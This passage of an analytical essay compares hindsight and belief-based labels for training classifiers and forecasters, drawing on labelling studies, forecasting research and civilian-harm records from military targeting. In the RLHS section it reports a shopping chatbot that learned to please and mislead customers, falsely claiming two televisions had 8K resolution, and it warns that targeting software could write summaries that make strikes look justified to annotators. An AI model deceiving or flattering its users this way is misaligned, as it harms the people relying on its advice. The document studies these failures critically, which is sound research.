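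To check whether the second group differed only because it knew more about the task's purpose, the researchers told a third group what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, but still asked only about the features. The gap between factual answers and verdicts remained. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference either. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people need more convincing to call a dog a violation than to call the same dog large, because a wrong verdict could harm somebody and a wrong description usually doesn't.

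The wording of a verdict label can change the threshold for applying it, even if all annotators see the same file. It may also change who gets the benefit of the doubt. Annotators asked whether an officer broke the rule by bombing a truck may favour the officer, but those asked whether the truck was a lawful target may favour the driver. The instructions should state the exact question, and the dataset should store it with each answer.

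The gap also appeared between models trained on the two kinds of label. Balagopalan and colleagues tested the models on new images and comments, counting the second group's verdicts as correct. Models trained on the factual answers were less accurate and found too many violations. Training on these answers reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or deleting 50–95% of the training data. For comments, switching to verdict labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, but results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

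This result depends partly on the choice of test labels. If the test labels had come from measuring the dogs, the models trained on factual answers might have been better at predicting which were large. The factual answers were people's impressions of the same photographs, not hindsight labels, and neither group of annotators learned anything afterwards. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the question annotators were asked and provides no evidence about hindsight bias.

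Balagopalan and colleagues cite an older study by Simon and Mahan, in which jurors were less likely to convict if they first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act. Asking for a probability first might likewise change the verdicts in blinded labelling, though Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant effect of order in their own, much simpler tasks. A labelling project could check for this effect by asking a few annotators for the verdict alone.

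### Rating advice after its consequences

Developers often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer and then making the preferred kind of answer more likely. People usually give these ratings straight after the conversation, when they can only guess how the advice will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens if the raters see the consequences first.

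Their main experiment used a shopping assistant. The chatbot could see a table of three products with their prices and eight features, but the customer could not see the features and had to ask. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy and compared pairs of conversations. Depending on the condition, it gave its preference either immediately or after learning whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. The researchers scored an unsuitable purchase as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

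When trained on immediate ratings, one of the chatbots learned to please customers and mislead them. Average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while customers' average score for their purchases fell to −0.71. In one example, a chatbot trained this way told the customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on ratings given after the consequences resulted in lower satisfaction, at 0.41, but the purchase score rose to 0.18.

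Liang and colleagues then tested another pair of chatbots, trained in the same two ways, on 200 people. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product was suitable.

| Average for people who used the chatbot | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
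| Later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they found out what they had bought.

The chatbot had the product table when it answered, so it had better information than the rater. When the customer learned that the television lacked 8K resolution, this outcome mostly helped the rater catch up with what the chatbot already had. In the drawbridge experiment, by contrast, nobody deciding whether to hire a bridge operator could know that a flood was coming. The chatbot result is therefore not clearly a case for judging decisions by their outcomes.

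The immediate ratings also had a flaw that more raters wouldn't have fixed. Raters learned about the products from the chatbot, so it could raise its rating by changing what they believed. Liang and colleagues remove this incentive by having a model simulate the consequences without reading the conversation. The method works even if the simulation is imperfect, because the chatbot cannot influence it. The purchase score was still positive, at 0.12, when the small chatbot's own underlying model simulated the consequences. Because the simulated consequences are samples of what might happen, their average is closer to a belief label than the name "hindsight simulation" suggests.

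The same flaw could affect reasonableness labels for targeting software. If the software writes the summaries that blinded annotators read, they may label a strike reasonable because the summary makes it look justified. Training the software on those labels would then teach it to write such summaries. The annotators need the original images and records, including anything the software had but left out.

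Liang and colleagues did not test raters who saw the product table but no consequences. Such a group might have done just as well, so it is hard to tell whether seeing the outcome helped or only seeing the missing facts did. When the table marked a feature as unspecified, a bad purchase could count against a chatbot that had honestly said it didn't know. The raters used in training were also simulated, and the consequence was simple and quick to establish. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with long, complicated effects would need a more elaborate simulation.

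### Forecasts trained on outcomes or on probabilities

A developer training a model to forecast events can label the same question in two ways. If the question is whether a spacecraft will complete an orbital flight by June, the hindsight label, assigned once June has passed, is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The other label is the price on a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. A price of 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 60%. The price is a belief label drawn from many people, and hindsight cannot distort it because they bet before anyone knows the outcome.

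In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) began by comparing the two kinds of label on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one small language model for getting close to the correct answer. For a second, Levy treated the answer as a percentage and drew a random result, so a problem with the answer 60 had the label 100 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Levy rewarded a third only for writing its answer in the right format. After 512 problems, the first model got about 75% right, the second 65% on average, and the third about 67.5%. With that little data, training on random outcomes worked slightly worse than training without any information about the answers.

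Levy then trained small models on the prices of 512 heavily traded questions. The smallest model's penalty for departing from the market price fell from 1.66 to 0.42, below the 0.62 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. In a separate attempt, Levy trained the models on resolved questions and their outcomes, and they ended up answering 50% to every question.

These results exaggerate the case for training on market prices. Levy measured success by agreement with those prices, so the results don't establish that the trained models predicted events better. The attempt to train on outcomes used different questions from other websites, and the models had to look up facts in old versions of Wikipedia instead of receiving a summary of the news. The training method also compares several answers to each question and divides their rewards by how much those rewards vary. Other researchers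 have since found that this division causes overconfidence when outcomes depend on chance. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets using it and says that it weakens the outcome-based results.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Turtel and colleagues in which training on outcomes improved a model's Brier score from 0.214 to 0.197, level with OpenAI's much stronger o1 model. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also trained a model on resolved events, without dividing the rewards by their variation. But it compared that model only with models that had no special training, so the experiment could test whether learning from outcomes helps, not whether training on prices would have helped more.

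Lee and colleagues argue that whether outcomes or market prices make better labels depends on how many similar questions the training data contains. For a rare event such as a presidential election, one outcome is a poor guide to the probability, and the market price is probably closer. With many similar questions, the luck in the outcomes averages out, but the market's mistakes may not. A model trained only on prices will also struggle to beat the market. The example of the sheds involves the same trade-off.

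Some developers combine outcomes with market probabilities. Lee and colleagues describe a method by Halawi and colleagues that accepts any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, forecasts from 60% to 75% counted as correct. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) blends outcomes with market probabilities because outcomes alone encouraged overconfidence, especially long before a deal was settled. The market probability has a weight of 0.3 when the companies announce the deal, and this falls to zero as the deal nears resolution.

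The market probability in that blend comes from seven days after the forecast. Lee and colleagues likewise suggest that a later price can be a better training label than the price on the day of the forecast, since it reflects news from the intervening period but less of the luck in the final outcome. Using a later price is sensible for training a forecaster, but it would be a mistake when labeling reasonableness.

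The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for matching a single outcome can encourage explanations that fit the outcome rather than beliefs that the evidence supported. Anyone who uses such a model to explain why a conclusion was reasonable should check its explanations as well as its probabilities.

The cleanest comparison in this area is in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), which examines two copies of a language model that other researchers had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the customer prefers. From these choices it must infer how much the customer cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. One copy was trained on the customer's true choices,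 and the other on the recommendations of a program that started with no knowledge of the customer and updated its probabilities correctly after each round. The starting model, task and training procedure were the same.

On new customers, the copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on true choices and about 33% for guessing. Its uncertainty also followed the program's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the other copy. Tsvilodub and colleagues then estimated each copy's beliefs about the customer from its internal numbers, and found that the copy trained on true choices held more information about the customer than it used in its recommendations. But the test measures agreement with the program, which favours the copy that learned from it.

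### Where the results agree and where they differ

The chemical plant, maths and flight experiments all support using labels that leave out luck when the evidence is ambiguous and examples are few. The advantage shrank or disappeared in the plant's natural set, and Lee and colleagues expect outcomes to become better labels than market prices when there are many similar cases. Hindsight labels are therefore a reasonable default for a large dataset of verified, mostly clear cases, but blinded probabilities are worth the extra work for a few hundred ambiguous ones.

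Hard labels did badly in the plant, while the flight program's recommendations did well, even though both name a single option. The plant's hard labels record only the most likely cause and ignore the rest of the uncertainty. The program weighs every set of preferences the customer might have by its probability before recommending a flight. In Jackson's drug example, the program would recommend the safe drug A, whereas a hard label would name whichever of B and C seemed more likely to be the cure, even if the evidence barely favoured it. Single answers can make good training labels if they are chosen by weighing the uncertainty.

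The shopping experiment supports labelling with later information because the raters knew less than the model, like the assessors in the example of the compounds with playgrounds.

None of these experiments tests a legal standard of reasonableness. The flight program comes closest because it shows what an ideal reasoner would recommend given the available information. But it gives only one answer, while reasonableness labels may allow several. Balagopalan and colleagues' annotators judged whether a rule was broken, not whether someone else's decision about it was reasonable. The experiments with market prices and the plant's costs involve no verdict.

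A direct test would need cases with verified outcomes and a panel that doesn't know those outcomes. Researchers could train one model on the panel's verdicts, another on its probability estimates and a third on the outcomes, then compare all three with the verdicts of a new blinded panel. Breast-screening programmes may be the easiest place to start, because they already have the original images, the later diagnoses and radiologists who do blinded reviews.

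## Scoring errors under each standard

The 1,000 buildings from the earlier example show how much the choice of test labels changes a classifier's error count. There are 200 fenced compounds (95% military), 300 sheds (60%) and 500 houses (4%). The standard lets people treat a building as military only if the probability that it is military is at least 0.9.

### One classifier, two scores

Suppose a classifier calls every compound military and everything else civilian.

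| | Tested on reasonableness labels | Tested on hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly called military | 200 | 190 |
| False positives | 0 | 10 |
| False negatives | 0 | 200 |
| Rightly called civilian | 800 | 600 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 79% |

The classifier follows the standard exactly, so it has no errors when scored against the reasonableness labels. Scored against the facts, it wrongly includes ten civilian compounds and leaves out 180 military sheds and 20 military houses.

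The classifier can't avoid most of those errors, because it can't tell the buildings within a group apart. It is most accurate when it gives each group the more common answer, which means calling the sheds military too. That gets 190 + 180 + 480 = 850 buildings right, so no classifier using this evidence can exceed 85%. But accuracy gives a missed depot and a bombed workshop equal weight. The army shouldn't want the extra six points, because gaining them means putting 120 civilian sheds on the list.

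The standard of 0.9 implies a different weighting, in which a false positive counts nine times as much as a false negative. At a probability of exactly 0.9, acting and holding back should be equally good. If a false negative has weight 1 and a false positive has weight c, then 0.1 × c = 0.9 × 1, so c = 9.

The images showed playgrounds at 12 compounds, nine of them civilian. A model that uses these images leaves all 12 off the list.

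| What the rule calls military | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy | Weighted cost | Errors against the old reasonableness labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 390 | 61.0% | 390 | 200 |
| Compounds | 10 | 200 | 79.0% | 290 | 0 |
| Compounds without a playground | 1 | 203 | 79.6% | 212 | 12 |
| Compounds and sheds | 130 | 20 | 85.0% | 1,190 | 300 |

The model with the images misses three more military compounds but has the lowest weighted error because it avoids nine of the ten false positives. The most accurate rule has the highest weighted error, well above that of never calling anything military. Under the old reasonableness labels, the model has 12 misses, but nine of these are civilian compounds that it classified correctly, so a developer who saw only the last column would reject the better model.

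Weighting the two errors assumes that the standard expresses a trade-off between them. A lawyer may object that 0.9 is how sure an attacker has to be, and that nobody decided that mistaking one civilian building for a base is as bad as missing nine bases. In that case, it is better to report the two error counts without weights.

### What the Brier score measures

The Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, can grade a finished classifier as well as train one. A classifier that gives each group its true share p has an average penalty of p(1 − p) in that group, which is 0.0475 for the compounds, 0.24 for the sheds and 0.0384 for the houses. Weighted by group size, these penalties average 0.1007, the best expected score possible from this evidence. Treating the verdicts 1, 0 and 0 as probabilities gives each of the 210 errors a penalty of 1, for a score of 0.21.

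The score is calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the share of buildings that are military, which is 39% here, so it is 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.2379. Resolution measures how well the classifier separates the cases, by how far the true military share at each stated probability lies from 39%. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and that true share.

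| Probabilities given to compounds, sheds and houses | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39, 0.39, 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 0.2379 | 0.2379 |
| 0.95, 0.60, 0.04 | 0 | 0.1372 | 0.2379 | 0.1007 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.0505 | 0.0784 | 0.2379 | 0.2100 |

The verdicts score worse because they imply certainty, which accounts for the 0.0505, and because they group the sheds with the houses, which lowers resolution by 0.0588. A developer can correct the first fault afterwards by replacing 1 with 0.95 and 0 with 0.25, the true share among sheds and houses combined, which lowers the score to about 0.16. To correct the second, the developer must return to the evidence.

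The ranking reverses when the labels record reasonableness. The verdicts score a perfect 0 and the true probabilities score 0.109, almost entirely because the sheds' true probability of 0.60 is far from their "no" label. A developer who tunes a classifier to that score will train it not to report the true probability for the sheds.

A Brier score above zero therefore doesn't prove a fault. The probabilities that Mohammadi Ruzbahani took from the chemical plant simulator's own rules were about as good as the evidence allowed, yet they scored 0.125 on the natural set and 0.092 on the stress set. The same formula produced both sets of probabilities, so the lower score reflects a different mix of cases, not better forecasts. Comparing Brier scores is safe only on the same cases. The best possible score also depends on the evidence, and falls from 0.101 to 0.094 with the playground images.

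### One outcome and many

An officer strikes a compound that is 95% likely to be military, and it turns out to be civilian, while a colleague strikes a shed that is 60% likely to be military, and it is. The colleague made the worse decision but got the better result. If each makes one such strike, this reversal happens 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.60), and 59% of the time both get the same result, which doesn't show who decided better. After 100 such strikes each, the first officer will have hit about five civilian buildings and the colleague about 40, and the chance of a reversal is negligible.

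Mohammadi Ruzbahani makes the general argument that regret measured with hindsight labels can't be used to grade a single decision fairly, because it compares the action with the choice of someone who already knew the cause. But subtracting one rule's regret from another's cancels that benchmark, because both rules faced the same best action, and leaves the difference between their actual losses. If each rule's choices depended only on the evidence and its developers fitted it on other cases, the average of that difference is an unbiased estimate of how much better one rule is than the other.

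This comparison doesn't require an estimate of what anyone should have believed, so it can serve as a check on a result that depends on belief labels. It is also noisier, which is why the gain on the plant's full stress set was no longer significant under hindsight scoring, although it was almost the same size.

Outside a simulator, the comparison is fair only if both rules are applied to the same cases or to randomly assigned ones. Someone also has to find out what each building was, whatever the rule decided. If the army inspects only the buildings it bombs, it never discovers a rule's false negatives, and a cautious rule looks better than it is.

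Averages don't show whether a particular person decided well. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that outcomes are a defensible measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker had the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. An officer whose army never reported back on earlier strikes had no chance to learn those probabilities. Using expert verdicts as the answer key avoids the effect of luck on outcomes, but it is expensive and depends on which experts one asks.

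Helzner's alternative needs no answer key. It estimates how closely someone's choices follow expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible results, each weighted by how probable the chooser thinks it is. In the model, the odds of choosing one option over another are e^(α × d), where d is the difference in expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and α is the chooser's sensitivity to that difference. At α = 0, the choices are random. At α = 20, the odds of choosing an option that is better by 0.1 are about 7.4 to 1. Helzner tried this on two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by having them choose which insurance claims to investigate. GPT-4o's sensitivity fell as Helzner raised the setting that makes its answers more random. Claude's data showed no clear trend, but they could have revealed only a very large one.

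A consistency score can expose erratic judgement, but it cannot replace either kind of label. Helzner notes that a perfectly consistent agent can still disagree with a correct key. An officer convinced that every walled compound is a base, for example, could act on that belief with complete consistency. Helzner also found that choices are much better evidence of sensitivity than of the beliefs behind it.

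### Should reasonable errors count?

Many people would say the ten civilian compounds shouldn't count against the classifier. It could not have told them apart from the other 190, and the only way to avoid them on the evidence available at the time was to give up all 200. A score that counts them as errors partly measures how hard the cases were.

The law of war offers some support for the ex ante standard. In *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, Corn (2024) notes that the Rome Statute defines nearly all targeting crimes by the decision to attack, without requiring any harm. A commander who launches an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm commits a crime even if nobody dies, while one who reasonably expected little harm does not, whatever the outcome. Corn, a former US Army lawyer, adds that requiring complete accuracy would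 set an impossible standard and reward an enemy for sheltering among civilians.

That is a good argument about guilt, but an error count doesn't have to assign guilt. What the evidence "could not show" also depends on what evidence people chose to collect. Nine of the ten unavoidable errors became avoidable once the developers had fresh images. If it takes 20 minutes to examine one compound, examining all 200 takes about 67 hours and spares nine civilian buildings. Nobody would think to do that calculation if no report had recorded the ten errors.

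Repeated strikes raise a harder objection. If each compound has a 95% chance of being military, it is more likely than not that at least one of the first 14 struck was civilian (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%), and practically certain that at least one of all 200 was. An operator who knows the error rate can therefore foresee hitting some civilian buildings, even if nobody knows which ones they are.

Hathaway, who wrote the reform section of Hathaway and Khan's article alone, finds this gap in the Pentagon's law of war manual. To show how hard it is to tell carelessness from bad luck, the manual quotes British prime minister Neville Chamberlain's 1938 description of a bomber crew missing its target at over 300 miles an hour. Hathaway replies that the manual doesn't address whether a crew that knows its aim is so poor should drop the bomb. Hathaway argues that a predictable and preventable pattern of mistakes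 can be reckless even if no single mistake is. The recklessness then lies in how the organisation designed its system. Corn accepts a related point about individuals, that a history of similar wrongful acts counts against a commander who pleads mistake.

A defender of the classifier can reply that the thirtieth compound is as likely to be military as the first, so if 95% was enough for one, it is enough for the other. Anyone who adopts a standard of 0.9 accepts that up to a tenth of the buildings will be civilian. If knowing an error rate made every error inexcusable, no hospital could run a screening programme. Corn's point about patterns doesn't help the critic much either, because it concerns earlier wrongful acts, and reasonable errors aren't wrongful.

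This seems right about the officer who acts on one compound, but wrong about whoever decided to use the classifier on 200. Given the error rate available at the time, that single decision could be expected to lead to mistaken strikes on ten civilian buildings. It needs its own reasonableness label, which should depend on whether the aim justified ten such errors and whether a feasible check would have prevented some of them. Repeated errors can also change how the officer's actions should be labeled. Once a review has shown that most of the mistaken strikes hit compounds with playgrounds, an officer who doesn't look for one is ignoring a known risk, so an error that was reasonable before the review can be unreasonable after it, even when the evidence on the screen is the same.

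*Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes* argues that the US military deserves blame as an institution as well as for certain individual actions. It proposes that judgements of "acceptable risk" to civilians should respect the moral equality of non-combatants. On that principle, an army that would require 0.99 confidence before striking among its own citizens presumably could not accept 0.9 abroad.

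### What excusing errors does to the record

If reviewers agree that the ten errors were reasonable and remove them from the data, only military compounds remain, so the next classifier learns an overconfident probability of 1 for the group. Removing the errors also discards the best clue to fixing the system, which is that nine of the ten misclassified compounds had playgrounds. Without that evidence, there is no longer a reason to order new images. These problems arise even if excusing the errors was fair to everyone involved.

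The American records that Hathaway and Khan studied show gaps of this kind in a large organisation. The records cover allegations of civilian harm from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Military reviewers accepted just over 200 allegations as credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians, and rejected about 1,100. Khan and colleagues at the New York Times also visited many of the sites, and their findings differed from the military's files.

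| | Cases the military accepted | Sites the journalists visited |
|---|---|---|
| Forces mistook civilians for fighters | 4% | 17% |
| Forces failed to detect civilians nearby | About 20% | 37% |
| The strike killed or injured children | 27% | 62% |

The sites may not be typical of all the strikes, but the journalists counted nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military did. The difference in the first row matters most for a classifier, because anyone who trained or tested one on the military's files would have concluded that mistaken identity was a minor problem.

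Many of the missing errors were never recorded in the files. Reviewers relied on video that often lasted only seconds or minutes, and across more than 1,300 records they visited the site of a strike only once. They rejected over half of the "non-credible" allegations because they found no strike in the area in their logs, although the logs were unreliable. One strike was logged in west Mosul, but the target was a power supply structure in an apartment complex more than eight kilometres away in the east. After another strike in Mosul, a reviewer was about to reject the allegation as unproven because the video was missing, but repeated requests produced it, and it showed civilians in the blast.

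In other cases people misread the result. In November 2016, a task force searching for an explosives factory north of Raqqa saw white bags in a compound and hit a truck that had left it. Operators thought they saw secondary explosions, took them as proof that the truck had carried explosives, and got approval to strike three buildings. A later review found no secondary explosions and no explosives. The compound was more likely a cotton gin. The first strike had been recorded as a success, and that false hindsight label helped justify the next one.

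Even when reviewers accepted that civilians had died, they rarely looked for a cause. Just under 12% of the credible cases led to a full investigation, and only about a quarter included a further review, recommendations or lessons. The cotton gin case got no full investigation, on the ground that one would reveal nothing new. The forms had no boxes for causes, so it was hard to count how often the same problem recurred.

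Some errors happened repeatedly. Forces scanned houses briefly from the air, saw nobody and concluded that they were empty, although the coalition and its partners had told residents to shelter at home. In March 2017, planners struck a supposed weapons factory in Tabqa, Syria, using intelligence that was 10 and 28 months old and described the building's earlier use as a bakery. The organisation had therefore seen the problem of outdated intelligence nine years before Minab, even if an officer there might call an outdated file bad luck.

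Bad logs and short videos would spoil the record under any standard, so the idea of a reasonable error is not to blame for all of this. But a finding that a strike was lawful can also end the inquiry too soon. Before a strike in west Mosul in March 2016, surveillance showed ten children playing near the target. Planners classed them as passers-by and chose to attack at night. One participant objected that, given local customs, the children probably lived there. The military later accepted that ten children had died and concluded that the coalition had fully complied with the law. The journalists counted 21 civilian dead. Planners of later strikes need to read that objection, whether or not the legal finding was right.

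People can also distort belief labels by adjusting them to get a decision approved. Before a strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015, the estimate of civilian deaths was zero, but as many as 70 people died. The US Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that staff had spent hours reworking the target to make the casualty estimate "executable", and called this standard practice. One bad estimate is weak evidence of this practice, but average civilian deaths over many strikes with an estimate of zero would soon reveal it. Hathaway therefore wants to hold these specialists responsible for a consistent failure to predict casualties.

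An army can forgive a reasonable error and still require that it stay in the data. A commander might worry that a permanent list of errors will make officers too cautious or tempt them to hide mistakes. Hathaway suggests disciplining people for failing to keep strike records, which doesn't risk making them hesitate in combat. Corn gives officers another reason to keep records, because a commander who investigates possible failures and uses the lessons has evidence of good faith if a later attack goes wrong.

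### A report with both standards

The figures below are for the classifier that calls only the compounds military, unless the row names another.

| What to report | In the example | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| False positives and false negatives against hindsight labels | 10 and 200 | More than one in ten of the buildings on the list are civilian, so the system falls short of the 0.9 standard. |
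| The same counts against reasonableness labels, with the date of the evidence the assessors saw | 0 and 0; for the model with playground images, 0 and 12 | Misses rise when the model gets better evidence, so the labels are out of date. |
| Reasonable errors, sorted by what the cases have in common | 10, of which nine had a playground | Errors share a visible feature, so somebody is skipping a useful check. |
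| Correct results that the evidence could not justify | 0 | Good luck is hiding careless decisions. |
| Brier score, beside the best possible score on the same evidence | 0.21 for the verdicts; 0.10 is possible | A wide gap means the system is overconfident or discards evidence. |
| Stated probability or harm, beside what happened on average | 1 against 0.95; 0 against 0.25 | Estimates cluster just inside the limit for approval and results are worse, so people may be adjusting them. |
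| Average cost, beside that of another rule on the same cases | 0.290 per building; 0.212 with playground images | A rule that follows the standard perfectly does worse than an available alternative. |
| Cases with an unknown outcome | 0 of 1,000 | The share is large, or reviewers count unknown cases as successes. |
| Errors to expect from the planned use | 10 in 200 strikes | Operators call each error unforeseeable, or the count runs well above the forecast. |
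| Changes made after reasonable errors | New images of all compounds | The same error returns after a review has excused it. |
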